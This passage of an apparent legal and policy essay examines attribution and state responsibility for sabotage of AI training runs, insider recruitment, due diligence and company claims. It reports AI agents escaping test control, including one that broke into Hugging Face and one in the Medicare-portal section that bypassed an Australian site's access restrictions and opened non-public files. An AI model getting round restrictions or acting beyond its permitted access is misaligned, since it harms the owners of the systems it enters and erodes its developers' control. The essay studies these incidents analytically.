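The evidence from the malware was also weak. Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of Global Times, interviewed Xiao Xinguang, the head of the security company Antiy. He said that RapperBot and HailBot both descend from Mirai, whose source code leaked in 2016, and that so much reused code makes their controllers hard to trace. He still thought that RapperBot's operators had a somewhat American cultural background, and that HailBot's operators were hostile to China because HailBot's code contained text meant to incriminate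 it. The article also warned of "state-level" involvement.

The words "hail china mainland", which early HailBot samples displayed, are weak evidence for a political conclusion. Antiy's *Analysis of Three Variants of the HailBot Botnet Attacking DeepSeek* found that the words had been changed in some samples, which any programmer with the code could do in seconds. Antiy also did not independently confirm the attack. Its *Analysis of Botnet Samples Related to Attacks on Deepseek* (2025) relies on XLab for the link between the botnets and DeepSeek.

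Xiao may have been partly right about RapperBot. American prosecutors charged a 22-year-old from Oregon in August 2025 with helping to run it, and Tencent Technical Engineering's *Inside the RapperBot DDoS Botnet* lists DeepSeek among the botnet's targets. An American operator would fit XLab's theory that the attackers were for hire, but his nationality is not evidence of an American government operation, and that government prosecuted him. Nobody has publicly shown who paid for the attacks or why. The evidence supports a claim that criminals disrupted DeepSeek's service, but it falls well short of what China would need to justify countermeasures against the United States.

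### When the intruder is an AI agent

Investigators can no longer assume that someone intended a serious intrusion. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Interruptrr's *When AI Escapes* notes that less than a week later OpenAI took responsibility for an agent that had escaped its control during testing. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, identifies two OpenAI models behind the attack, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

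That confusion was brief and stayed inside one country, but the Australian case was more worrying. According to Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, OpenAI's agents got into Australian systems in June, OpenAI discovered this in August, and the Australian government heard about it in September. If the victim had been China and had noticed in June, Washington would have had no honest explanation for two months, because OpenAI did not know about the intrusion.

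Christopher LaRoche argued for a US-China hotline in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November 2026, because it is hard to convince a rival that an AI agent's intrusion was unintended. In the extracts that The Straits Times quotes, he calls a hotline only "a step in the right direction". That caution is sensible, because a guilty government would use the hotline to give the same denial as an innocent one. An innocent government would need evidence for its denial, probably the agent's instructions and activity logs, but a private company holds these and may not want a foreign government to read them.

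Signs of autonomy in the attack would not prove who was responsible either. States can use autonomous agents on purpose, and an expert quoted by SC Media said that humans chose the targets and set the objectives in the Taiwanese intrusion. A saboteur could also release an agent deliberately and call the result an accident. American guidance of 16 October 2026 treats actions that agents take without instructions as "control incidents", separate from those an adversary directs. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* notes that the two may need different investigations even when their results look the same.

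In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, experts warn that leaders may have only minutes to decide whether an AI system's intrusion was a rival's attack. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposes that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled attacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. The rule would reduce accidents, but outsiders could not easily check whether a government was following it.

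Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* quotes two optimistic replies to such fears, that retaliation for cyberattacks tends to stay limited and that American officials would not jump to conclusions about a power failure. The article counters that both assume a judicious president. The optimists have the better case for a spoiled training run, because a government can wait for an investigation before responding. A blackout like the one in case 4 would leave much less time to investigate.

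### Whether deterrence needs attribution

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can deter "regardless of whether the sabotage can be attributed". They are right in one respect. A government deciding whether to fund a bid for superintelligence cares about the chance that the project will fail, and the saboteur's identity hardly affects that chance. The government may therefore decide against a project it expects to be sabotaged, even if it doesn't know who would do it.

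But they also want states to respond to a dangerous project with escalating interventions that communicate their discomfort. A government that receives an anonymous warning doesn't know whose discomfort to relieve or with whom to negotiate. There are also more than two possible senders. Hendrycks and Khoja worry about states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia. A third state could sabotage an American training run, leave some Chinese text in the code and benefit from the resulting dispute between the United States and China.

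Preventive disruption can work without attribution, at least for a time, but controlling the escalation that follows requires attribution. Legal remedies also depend on attribution, because a victim can claim reparation only from the state that wronged it.

### An international attribution body

Several groups have proposed that someone other than the victim investigate. In 2017 researchers at RAND suggested a consortium of technical and academic experts, with no government members, to examine major incidents and publish its findings. In 2018 ICT4Peace proposed a looser network of organisations that would review each other's attributions.

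The closest working precedent for an international body that attributes cyber sabotage is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In 2018 its members voted to let it identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and in 2020 its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine. Syria and Russia rejected the findings. The organisation had a treaty that plainly banned the weapons and physical samples to test. A body investigating cyber sabotage would have neither, and it could not compel an intelligence service to share what it knew.

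A body without governments would probably look fairer, but it would lose access to intercepted messages and human sources, which often establish which agency an operator works for. It would also be too slow for a crisis. Peer review could still help in cases like DeepSeek's, where most of the published evidence came from companies in the victim's own country. Laboratories abroad could have tested the claims about American addresses and the two botnets if XLab had shared its records with them.

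The most realistic task for such a body is the first step in any investigation, establishing whether somebody altered a training run or whether an AI agent acted without instructions. It could leave governments to name the state responsible. Developers would have to give it access to some of their most valuable records, and many would refuse unless they trusted it to keep them secret. A court might also give weight to a credible finding. In the Bosnian case, the International Court of Justice treated facts that a criminal tribunal had established at trial as highly persuasive, though an expert panel without a court's procedures could expect less deference.

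## When a state answers for insiders, hackers and companies

A victim that can prove who sabotaged its training run still has to connect that person to a state. The connection is automatic if the saboteur was an officer in a rival state's military cyber unit. But states do not normally answer for the acts of private parties, such as a bribed engineer, a freelance hacker or an AI company. The Articles on State Responsibility contain several exceptions, and a claim about AI sabotage will often depend on one of them.

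### Who acts for a state

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is the state's own conduct, whether a minister or a junior technician carries it out. If an intelligence agency hacks into a training cluster, the hack therefore counts as the state's act without further inquiry. In decisions on the Articles collected by the United Nations, a World Trade Organization panel and several arbitral tribunals treated this rule as customary law.

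A state is responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity, even when they disobey orders. In the *Caire* case (1929), two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their official status and the means it gave them. Article 7 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility now states the rule. A state would therefore be responsible if a cyber officer with orders to copy a rival's model weights deleted them instead, but not if an officer wrecked a training run from home to settle a private score.

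Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that domestic law empowers to exercise public authority, such as a private security firm whose staff guard prisoners. A company with legal authority to carry out offensive cyber operations might qualify. An AI developer does not qualify just because the state owns part of it. A company that the law requires to help the intelligence services on request probably does not qualify either, since the law imposes a duty on it without giving it public authority.

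Everybody else falls under Article 8, which attributes a private person's conduct to the state if that person was following the state's instructions or was under its direction or control. Mačák (2016) argues in *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility* that instructions, direction and control are three separate standards, so a victim needs to prove only one. Under each standard, the instructions, direction or control must relate to the sabotage itself. A hacker who works for a ministry does not act for the state if he attacks an AI company in his own time and on his own initiative, and neither does a company that hacks back without being asked.

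### How much control is enough

A state's instructions are often the hardest link to prove, because few governments put them in writing. Victims therefore tend to argue that the state controlled the attacker, but international courts have disagreed about how much control victims must show.

The stricter test comes from *Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had funded, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government who committed abuses against civilians. The International Court of Justice accepted that the contras depended heavily on American support, but it would not attribute the abuses to the United States without proof of "effective control" over the operations in which they happened. It held that helping to select targets and plan operations did not meet this test.

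In 1999 the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal adopted a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. The test was whether Yugoslavia had "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb forces, meaning that it helped plan and supervise their military operations as well as funding and equipping them. Yugoslavia did not need to have directed each operation. The tribunal saw no reason for the law to require a high degree of control in every situation.

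The International Court of Justice (2007) returned to the question in its Bosnian genocide judgment. Serbia had paid and supplied the Bosnian Serb army that murdered more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica. The Court first asked whether that army was so dependent on Serbia that it was a Serbian state organ in all but name. ILSA's *State Responsibility for Acts of Non-State Actors* describes this as a test of complete dependence, and the Bosnian Serbs were too independent to meet it. The Court then applied the effective control test and found no proof that Serbia had directed the massacre. It accepted that the overall control test might be suitable for deciding whether a war is international, the question in *Tadić*, but found it unpersuasive as a test of state responsibility.

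Effective control therefore governs state responsibility. Vice-President Al-Khasawneh dissented, arguing that the test is unsuitable for international crimes that a state and a group commit with a common purpose. Cassese (2007), in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*, also defended overall control, though he was not a neutral critic because he was one of the judges who decided *Tadić*. Al-Khasawneh's argument would be difficult to extend to AI sabotage, which is not an international crime of that kind. But the critics have a point about incentives, because a test that requires proof of direction rewards governments for supporting violent groups without inquiring closely into what they do.

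The same incentive exists with hackers. Suppose a government gives a criminal group money, malware and a list of foreign AI laboratories, and lets it choose when and how to attack. If the group then destroys a training run, the victim probably cannot attribute the destruction to the government under the effective-control test. The victim might have a better chance under the overall-control test, but the *Tadić* judges meant that test for organised, hierarchical groups. For individuals and loose groups, which include many hackers, they too required specific instructions or the state's public approval afterwards.

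Security companies use "state-sponsored", which is not a legal category, for salaried officers, contractors, and criminals whom a government merely tolerates. The law treats these groups quite differently. Anthropic's report that a Chinese state-sponsored group had misused Claude Code was therefore a starting point for arguing that China was legally responsible, but would not have been enough to establish it.

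A state is responsible for the help it gives a group, even if it isn't responsible for the group's attack. In *Nicaragua* the Court held that the United States had violated the ban on force by arming and training the contras, and the rule of non-intervention by funding them. A government that supplied hackers with tools for stopping a rival's military AI project might likewise be responsible for unlawful intervention. In the 2015 report that set out the norms, the UN experts also said that states must not use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts.

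### An insider case from 1917

The best precedent for case 2, in which a recruited employee secretly weakens a training run, comes from Germany's sabotage campaign in the United States during the First World War. An explosion destroyed the Black Tom munitions depot in New York harbour in July 1916, and a fire destroyed a shell factory at Kingsland, New Jersey, in January 1917. The fire started at an employee's workbench, and American lawyers later accused German agents of recruiting him.

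The two countries set up a claims commission after the war. According to the US State Department's *Petitions for rehearings in the so-called sabotage cases*, the commission decided both cases in Germany's favour in October 1930. The Americans then obtained an old magazine containing a hidden message from one German agent, Fred Herrmann, to another, Paul Hilken. *The Explosion and the Testimony* says Herrmann wrote it in lemon juice and coded pinpricks. He referred to the attack on the depot and asked for $25,000 to help pay for another attack. The Americans used the message to reopen the cases, and in 1939 the commission found that German agents had destroyed both sites and that Germany was liable. It made 153 awards that October.

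The International Law Commission cites these cases in support of the rule on instructions in Article 8. They are an imperfect precedent because the commission that decided them applied a special agreement between the two countries, and Germany's representative had withdrawn before the final decision. But they show that a state can owe compensation for what private recruits do inside foreign factories in peacetime. The victims waited more than twenty years for a finding that Germany was responsible.

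### Four versions of the recruited employee

The answer in case 2 depends on what passed between the employee and the foreign intelligence service.

If the service paid the employee and told them to weaken the training run, the sabotage counts as the state's conduct. Article 8 does not require the state to supervise the work or choose the method, as long as the employee carried out its instruction. It doesn't matter that the employee is a private citizen of the victim state, or that adjusting a training run's settings is not a governmental activity. Payment isn't essential, though it leaves better evidence than a conversation.

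Threats against the employee's family lead to the same result. Duress may excuse the employee in a criminal trial, but it does not excuse the state that made the threats. Coercion also gives the victim state more grounds for complaint. If foreign officers entered its territory to make the threats, they exercised their own government's power there without consent, which most states regard as a breach of sovereignty. The treatment of relatives at home may also violate human rights law.

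It is much harder to hold a state responsible for a sympathiser whom it only encouraged. In *Nicaragua*, the Court found that the CIA had encouraged the contras to break the law of war by giving them a manual on guerrilla operations. It held that this encouragement was itself unlawful, but did not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States. A government that published articles praising anyone who slowed down a rival's AI would be in a similar position, except that publishing them may not break any rule. The line is less clear when an intelligence officer tells a particular engineer, over several dinners, that somebody should do something about the next training run. A court might well treat that as an instruction if it had evidence of the conversations.

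The hardest case is a recruited employee who exceeds their instructions. Article 7 does not apply, because the recruit is not an official, so the Commission asks whether the extra conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. If the employee was told to slow a run by a week and accidentally ruined it, the damage was incidental to the mission. An employee told to copy some files would clearly go beyond the mission by setting fire to the building out of anger at a manager.

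Employees who were told only to spy fall between those examples. The Commission says that a state that gives private people *lawful* instructions does not generally take on the risk that they will act unlawfully. If espionage is lawful, a government could say that it asked for copies of the research plans and that the employee corrupted the data on their own initiative. On the access-based view, the instruction to spy was probably unlawful too, so the government would have a weaker claim to rely on that rule. The exception for effective control would still help the victim if the handler was directing the employee day by day, because the employee's conduct then stays attributable to the state even when the employee ignores a particular order.

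### Whether recruiting is a wrong in itself

Suppose the company discovers the recruited employee before anything happens to the run. The recruitment is attributable to the state because the officer who did it is a state organ, but the victim still has to identify a rule that the officer broke.

International law has no general rule against recruiting a foreigner as an agent, and governments that catch each other doing it usually expel diplomats and prosecute the recruit. Whether recruitment is wrongful depends on the unsettled law on espionage. If spying is not wrongful in itself, it is hard to see why persuading somebody to spy would be. If unauthorised access by a state breaches sovereignty, recruiting an insider to provide that access is at least preparation for a breach. But preparation alone is not normally a breach. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the International Court of Justice distinguished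 preparing for a wrongful act from committing it, and treated only the act itself as a breach.

Recruitment can break a more specific rule. A diplomat at an embassy who recruits an engineer violates the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which requires diplomats to respect local law and stay out of the host country's internal affairs. An officer who enters the country under a false identity to meet the engineer may breach its sovereignty by operating there, as the Czech position suggests. Online recruitment is the safest kind in practice and also in law, since an officer who finds the engineer through a professional networking site and never leaves home breaks neither rule.

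Once the employee acts, the victim can complain about the sabotage and treat the recruitment as part of it, but must still show that the sabotage breached an obligation. On the permissive view, a rival could admit paying the employee and still deny acting unlawfully, provided the model was an ordinary commercial one.

Domestic law is much stricter. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation, and it defines damage to include impairing the integrity of data or a program. An employee who is allowed to use a computing cluster can therefore still commit the crime by deliberately corrupting a model. Britain's National Security Act 2023 goes further and makes sabotage punishable by up to life imprisonment. The offence covers temporary losses of function or reliability, and it requires a purpose prejudicial to Britain's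 safety or interests and a connection with a foreign power. Intending to benefit that power is enough to establish the connection, so a sympathiser who acted without instructions could be imprisoned for sabotage even if the foreign state bore no responsibility for it.

The employee is usually easier to prosecute than the handler. A trial may deter future recruits and put evidence of foreign involvement on record, but a conviction does not oblige the foreign state to pay for the lost training run.

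The case of the ByteDance intern dismissed in 2024 shows that an insider can do real damage without foreign help. ByteDance denied online rumours that the incident had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars, and said its commercial models were unharmed. Chinese media reported that the intern was unhappy about how the company allocated resources. ByteDance then sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. No evidence has emerged of a foreign state's involvement, so this was a dispute between a Chinese company and its former intern that raised no question of international responsibility and has very little value as a precedent for state sabotage.

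### When a government takes credit afterwards

Under Article 11, a state can become responsible for private conduct that it "acknowledges and adopts" as its own. The leading example is the Tehran hostage crisis, which began when militants seized the American embassy and its staff on 4 November 1979. The International Court of Justice (1980) did not regard Ayatollah Khomeini's earlier general denunciations of the United States as an instruction to seize the embassy, but it did find that Iran had failed in its duty to protect the embassy.

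Khomeini later decreed that the hostages would remain until the United States returned the former Shah and his property. Other Iranian authorities endorsed and followed this policy. In the Court's view, the occupation had by then become an act of the Iranian state.

Praise alone would not have been enough, because a state has to treat the conduct as its own. Governments therefore choose their words carefully. After Israelis captured the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960, for example, Israel's foreign minister described them to the UN Security Council as a "volunteer group".

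If patriotic hackers deleted a rival's saved work, as the intruder does in case 3, a minister who congratulated them would probably not make the deletion an act of the state. The answer would be different if the hackers encrypted the work and the minister announced that the victim would get the key once it lifted its export controls. The government would then be using a private wrong as its own bargaining tool, much as Iran did. A state that wants its sabotage to deter others faces a related problem, because claiming credit may also make it legally responsible.

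### The duty to stop others

A government that denies any connection with the hackers can still be responsible for failing to act against them. This duty of due diligence comes mainly from *Corfu Channel* (1949), in which the International Court of Justice inferred that Albania knew about the mines in its waters. The court held Albania liable for the damage and deaths because it had not warned the approaching British ships, and did not need to decide who had laid the mines.

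The Court's wording covers only what a state "knowingly" allows, but most of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 experts thought a state could also breach the duty if it should have known about a harmful cyber operation and didn't. They did not think the duty required a state to monitor every network on its territory, and they limited it to operations with serious adverse consequences for the victim's rights. A state that knows about such an operation must take reasonably available steps to stop it, but need not succeed.

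*World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007) explains how a state can lose a case even when the acts at issue are not attributed to it. The Court did not hold Serbia liable for committing genocide, but found that it had broken the Convention by failing to prevent genocide. The Convention's duty to prevent genocide is stricter than any duty that applies to hacking, but the structure of the argument is the same, since Serbia was responsible for its own inaction and not for the killings.

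If the intruder in case 3 were working through rented servers in a third country, the victim could send that country the addresses and ask it to disconnect the servers. A government that could easily do so but ignored the request for six weeks would have a case to answer, even if it had no link with the intruder. The duty also makes it harder for the rival to blame private criminals, because their government can then be expected to stop them.

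It would not help much with the corrupted web pages in case 1. The state that hosts them may not know what they are for, the consequences may take months to appear, and a government that removed foreign websites whenever a developer complained would soon be censoring ordinary speech. On the permissive view, poisoning a commercial model violates nobody's rights, so the host state would not have to stop it.

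States disagree on whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the African Union accept that it does. Britain argued in 2021 that no specific rule of this kind exists yet. It pointed out that the UN experts had put the idea among their voluntary norms and written only that states "should" not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts. New Zealand was unconvinced in 2020 that a cyber-specific obligation had emerged, and Israel has described what states do in practice as voluntary cooperation. The United States has not publicly accepted a binding duty.

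These governments have practical reasons for their caution. Attackers everywhere rent American servers, so a strict duty would lead to constant complaints against the United States. A breach would also entitle the victim to take countermeasures, even if the other country had only been slow to act. Governments also worry that they would have to monitor private networks much more closely to comply.

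The duty its supporters describe is more modest than these fears suggest, because a state must act only once it knows about the harmful activity, and then need only take reasonable steps. Britain's argument about the word "should" is also weaker than it looks, because a later voluntary norm on computers does not repeal the general obligation about territory that *Corfu Channel* stated. But the sceptics are right that states have rarely accused each other of breaching the duty online, so nobody can say with much confidence how quickly a government has to act or how serious the harm has to be.

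### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent built by OpenAI, a private American company, broke into an Australian government system without anyone ordering it to. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that on 18 June the agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. A website that publishes statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some of the information. The agent got around the restrictions, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The Australian government found no sign that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the non-public material consisted of aggregate statistics and internal file names.

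The same sort of agent could end up in a foreign developer's training cluster, and the developer's government would then have to consider whether the United States was responsible. This incident was not sabotage, and its target was not an AI programme.

An agent's autonomy makes little difference to whether a state is responsible for its actions. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, point out that neither Article 4 nor Article 8 depends on whether a human or a machine performed the act. If a military cyber command uses an agent, the agent's actions are the state's, and the state cannot plead that the software chose the target. Participants in the workshop described in Articles of War similarly found no difference in kind that would stop existing law from applying to cyber operations in general.

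An agent's autonomy may still affect whether there was a breach. An intervention has to be coercive, and a government whose agent departed from its task by accident was not trying to coerce anyone. On the access-based view, unauthorised entry may be a breach even without an intent to coerce.

Nayak and colleagues propose a treaty that would make a state responsible for an autonomous cyber weapon that acts within the limits the state has set. The state would not be responsible if it could show that the harm came from an action outside the weapon's programmed limits and that the weapon had scored well enough for human control when the state deployed it. They intend the treaty to close an accountability gap, but this exception could open a new one. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for an organ's conduct even when the organ exceeds its authority, so the exception would excuse some conduct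 for which states are arguably already responsible.

OpenAI is not an American state organ, and no American law gave it public authority to look up Australian health statistics. Under Article 8, the relevant "person" would be the company, with the agent as its tool. There is no sign in the published accounts that an American official instructed, directed or controlled the evaluation, so the intrusion isn't attributable to the United States on the known facts.

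Different facts could change that. If an American intelligence agency had asked OpenAI to get the files, the company would have been acting on instructions. If an agency had only commissioned research on Australian health spending, the instruction would have been lawful, and the United States would not normally be responsible if an agent broke in to carry it out. If government staff had run the test themselves and continued it after seeing the agent bypass the restrictions, the argument for control would be strong. The United States could also have adopted the intrusion later, for instance by keeping the files and defending its right to them, but there are no reports that it did.

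Due diligence adds little to Australia's case. OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, nearly two months after it happened, and a company's knowledge does not automatically count as its government's. In June, American officials had no obvious reason to know of any operation they could stop. The harm was also small, and probably below the threshold the Tallinn experts had in mind.

Since the attack on Hugging Face in July, American officials have known that a developer's agents can leave a test environment and break into outside systems, so the United States might find it harder to call the next intrusion unforeseeable. This matters because, under the wider reading of the duty, a government can be at fault if it should have known about a particular intrusion. But knowing that agents sometimes escape is very different from knowing about one attack in time to end it, so Australia would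 do better to ask for rules on testing and prompt notification than to wait for a claim based on due diligence.

Australia directed its complaints at the company. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as conveying Australia's "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese was angriest about the delay. OpenAI took 84 days from the intrusion to notify Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, and did so by emailing a public mailbox. Services Australia received the email on 10 September but did not tell the country's cyber intelligence agency until the 15th. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra.

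In the statements these outlets reported, Australia did not accuse the United States of violating its sovereignty or of failing to control a company on US territory. Australia had some basis for raising due diligence, because its published position is that a state that knows of a wrongful cyber operation from its territory should take reasonable steps to end it. But the facts did not fit that position well, and the United States is Australia's closest military ally.

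The government turned to domestic law instead. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the incident raised questions about whether the law had been broken. A taskforce is to consider whether a criminal offence occurred, whether to refer the matter to the police, and whether existing law is adequate. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, but the offences normally require intention, and OpenAI maintains that its models "took actions we did not intend". Since the agent cannot be charged, prosecutors would have to show that the company or someone in it had the required intention.

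## What private AI developers can claim and do, and when they become targets

Private companies train most frontier models, so a state that sabotages a rival's AI will usually damage a company's property. Under the law of state responsibility, however, the injured party entitled to claim is normally a state. Article 33 of the Articles on State Responsibility allows for rights that people and companies hold directly, and some human rights and investment treaties create such rights, but they seldom help a company when a foreign intelligence service hacks its data centre from abroad.

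A government can take up its company's claim, a practice called diplomatic protection. The government is then asserting a right of its own, so it decides whether to claim, how much to accept and when to give up. It may decline because the evidence would expose a spy or because a summit is coming. It can also trade the claim away. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the US Supreme Court upheld the president's power to take American companies' lawsuits against Iran out of American courts as part of the agreement that freed the embassy hostages.

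But the agreement let those companies bring claims to a new tribunal in The Hague, which eventually awarded American claimants more than $2 billion. A claims commission also made awards to victims of Germany's 1916 and 1917 sabotage in the United States. A developer's chance of compensation therefore depends at least as much on how persistently its government pursues the claim as on the strength of its evidence.

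### An American cluster in the Emirates

The position is more complicated when a developer trains abroad. Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, describes Stargate UAE, a five-gigawatt AI campus being built in Abu Dhabi under a US-UAE partnership. Suppose an American developer is training a model at such a site, and intruders working for a third state delete its saved work, as in case 3.

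If the intrusion breached any state's sovereignty, it most clearly breached that of the Emirates, because the machines are in Abu Dhabi and American ownership doesn't make the building American territory. The Emirati government could demand reparation and take countermeasures, or do nothing, perhaps because the saboteur is an important customer for its oil.

The United States could argue that the operation also had harmful effects on American soil, where the developer's engineers lost their work. The African Union's text supports that argument better than America's own cautious position does, because it recognises effects in a second state. If the argument fails, the United States could impose sanctions. States disagree about whether it could take countermeasures on behalf of the Emirates. Estonia's president argued in 2019 that other states may take countermeasures to support the victim,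 and France rejected the idea in the same year.

Diplomatic protection might give the United States a claim through the company. The leading case is *Barcelona Traction* (1970), in which Belgium blamed Spain for the ruin of a Canadian company that supplied electricity in Spain and had mostly Belgian shareholders. The International Court of Justice held that Belgium could not claim for the shareholders' losses, because any wrong was to the company, which was Canadian. Canada had stopped pursuing the matter years earlier, but the Court did not think this gave Belgium a right to claim, since a state is the "sole judge to decide whether its protection will be granted".

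A developer's corporate structure could therefore decide which state may bring a claim. If the American parent company owned the deleted work, the United States could take up its case. If a subsidiary registered in the Emirates owned the chips that an intruder destroyed, as in case 4, the claim for the chips would normally belong to the Emirates, even if Americans held every share.

A company usually has to seek a remedy in the courts of the responsible state before its own government can bring a claim on its behalf. Under the International Law Commission's 2006 articles on diplomatic protection, this requirement does not apply where the victim had no relevant connection with that state, so a developer that has never done business there should be exempt.

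It is harder to identify a rule that the saboteur broke. Diplomatic protection allows the United States to bring a claim, but the saboteur must still have violated an obligation it owed to the United States. The rules on the treatment of foreigners developed mainly to deal with governments that mistreat them on their own territory, so it is unclear how far these rules protect an American company from a state that hacks it in a third country.

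The developer might instead have a claim against its host state. American companies have no investment treaty with the Emirates, as Leeds Beckett University's *Investor Compensation for Amazon Data Centre Strikes in the Iran War* (2026) points out. Bahrain has an investment treaty with the United States, but the treaty's article on wartime losses requires compensation only if Bahrain's own forces requisitioned the property or destroyed it unnecessarily. For other wartime losses, Bahrain need only treat American investors as well as it treats local and other foreign investors.

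*In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) notes that investment treaties also typically promise "full protection and security", which requires the host to take reasonable care. A developer could rely on this clause if the host government knew of an intruder and gave no warning. But many treaties have exceptions for national security, and the host, rather than the saboteur, would pay for a successful claim.

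### Suing the saboteur's government

A company can sue without its government's help, but foreign states are generally immune. In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act lists the exceptions, including one for wrongful acts that cause injury or property damage inside the country. At first sight, this exception seems to cover the sabotage of an American data centre.

*Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017) makes that exception very hard to use against hackers. An American citizen in Maryland alleged that the Ethiopian government had infected his computer with spyware and recorded his internet calls. A federal appeals court in Washington held that the exception applies only if the entire wrong takes place in the United States. Ethiopia was immune because the spying had been planned abroad and the infected email sent from there. A developer would be in the same position if a foreign state's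 hacker stopped its training run from overseas. Even on a looser reading, the exception would not cover the cluster in Abu Dhabi, because the damage occurred outside the United States.

English law is somewhat more generous. In 2022 the High Court in London allowed the Saudi dissident Ghanem Al-Masarir to sue Saudi Arabia over spyware on his phones, although much of the operation had taken place abroad. But the British exception to state immunity covers only personal injury and damage to tangible property, so it would help a developer whose chips were burned out more than one whose model was corrupted.

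A developer would have a better chance in case 2 if the foreign officer had recruited the employee inside the United States. American courts refused Chile immunity for the car bomb that killed its former foreign minister, Orlando Letelier, in Washington in 1976. Letelier's family won a judgment but could not collect it from Chile's state airline. Chile paid about $2.6 million only after the two governments referred the matter to a commission, which made its award in 1992.

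Private contractors are easier to sue than the governments that hire them. WhatsApp sued NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments, and an American appeals court refused NSO immunity in 2021. A jury later awarded WhatsApp about $168 million. The judge cut this to roughly $4 million but also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. An AI developer that traced an attack on its systems to a hacking firm with assets in a friendly country might get a similar order.

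### Who pays for the loss

Insurance may matter more than any of these claims, but many policies exclude war. The main test of this exclusion was NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world in June 2017. Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, and several of its insurers refused to pay because its policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government.

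New Jersey's courts sided with Merck. An appeals court held in 2023 that the exclusion required some kind of military action and did not cover an attack that reached a drug company through accounting software. The parties settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court could rule. The food company Mondelez had settled a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich, in 2022.

Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's security or ability to function. Sabotage that affected a single developer might fall outside that exclusion, but some policies exclude more. Under model clauses that the London market published in 2021, attribution depends primarily on whether the government of the country where the affected computers are located has blamed another state. A developer with such a policy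 could lose its cover if its own government blamed another state for the attack, so it would have a financial reason to prefer that the government not do so.

Physical attacks are no easier to insure. Abuwasel warns that ordinary property and business-interruption policies often exclude acts of war. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh, quoted in iDNES.cz's *Datová centra pod íránskou palbou*, says insurers are reluctant to take on some of the risks to data centres. The operator may also owe its customers refunds. In a 2017 case, the war in Yemen had closed Saudi airspace and stopped a charter flight. Dubai's courts made an aviation company bear the loss because such disruption was foreseeable. Abuwasel expects the courts to treat a disabled data centre in much the same way.

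### Naming the attacker and hacking back

Companies can also publicly accuse a state, as Google did in 2010, when it reported attacks from China, and as Anthropic did in 2025. An accusation may warn other developers and put pressure on a reluctant government, but it has no formal legal effect, because only a state can invoke another state's responsibility.

In October 2026 attackers disabled internet-connected refrigeration in about 700 French shops, destroying tonnes of food, according to a Bulgarian opinion article, 24 часа's *Русия въвлича Иран в своята хибридна война срещу Европа*. The shops bore the losses, but governments led the response. The European Union blamed Iran, France's foreign minister promised to seek sanctions, and Paris prosecutors opened an investigation. The attack resembles case 4 on a smaller scale because the saboteurs used software to shut down cooling.

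A developer that breaks into an intruder's server to disable it usually commits a crime. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no exception for victims who hack back, and the country where the server is located probably has a similar law. Bills to permit limited hacking back failed in Congress in 2017 and 2019. The developer could also harm a bystander, since the saboteur may have hijacked someone else's computer, such as a hospital's. A safer method is to ask a court for control of the attackers' internet domains, which Microsoft has done many times to cut criminals off from the computers they had infected.

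American policy has become more favourable to private cyber operations. The Trump administration's cyber strategy of March 2026 promised companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks, but a strategy cannot amend a criminal statute. The June 2026 executive order on defending AI systems gives developers a stronger claim to government help but does not authorise them to attack. A House bill of August 2025 would go further by reviving letters of marque, the commissions that governments once gave to private warships, for use against foreign cybercriminals.

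If a company hacked back under such a commission, or on an agency's instructions, the hack would probably count as an act of the United States. It could then qualify as a countermeasure, which only a state can take, but the United States would also be responsible if the company hit the wrong server.

### When a data centre becomes a military objective

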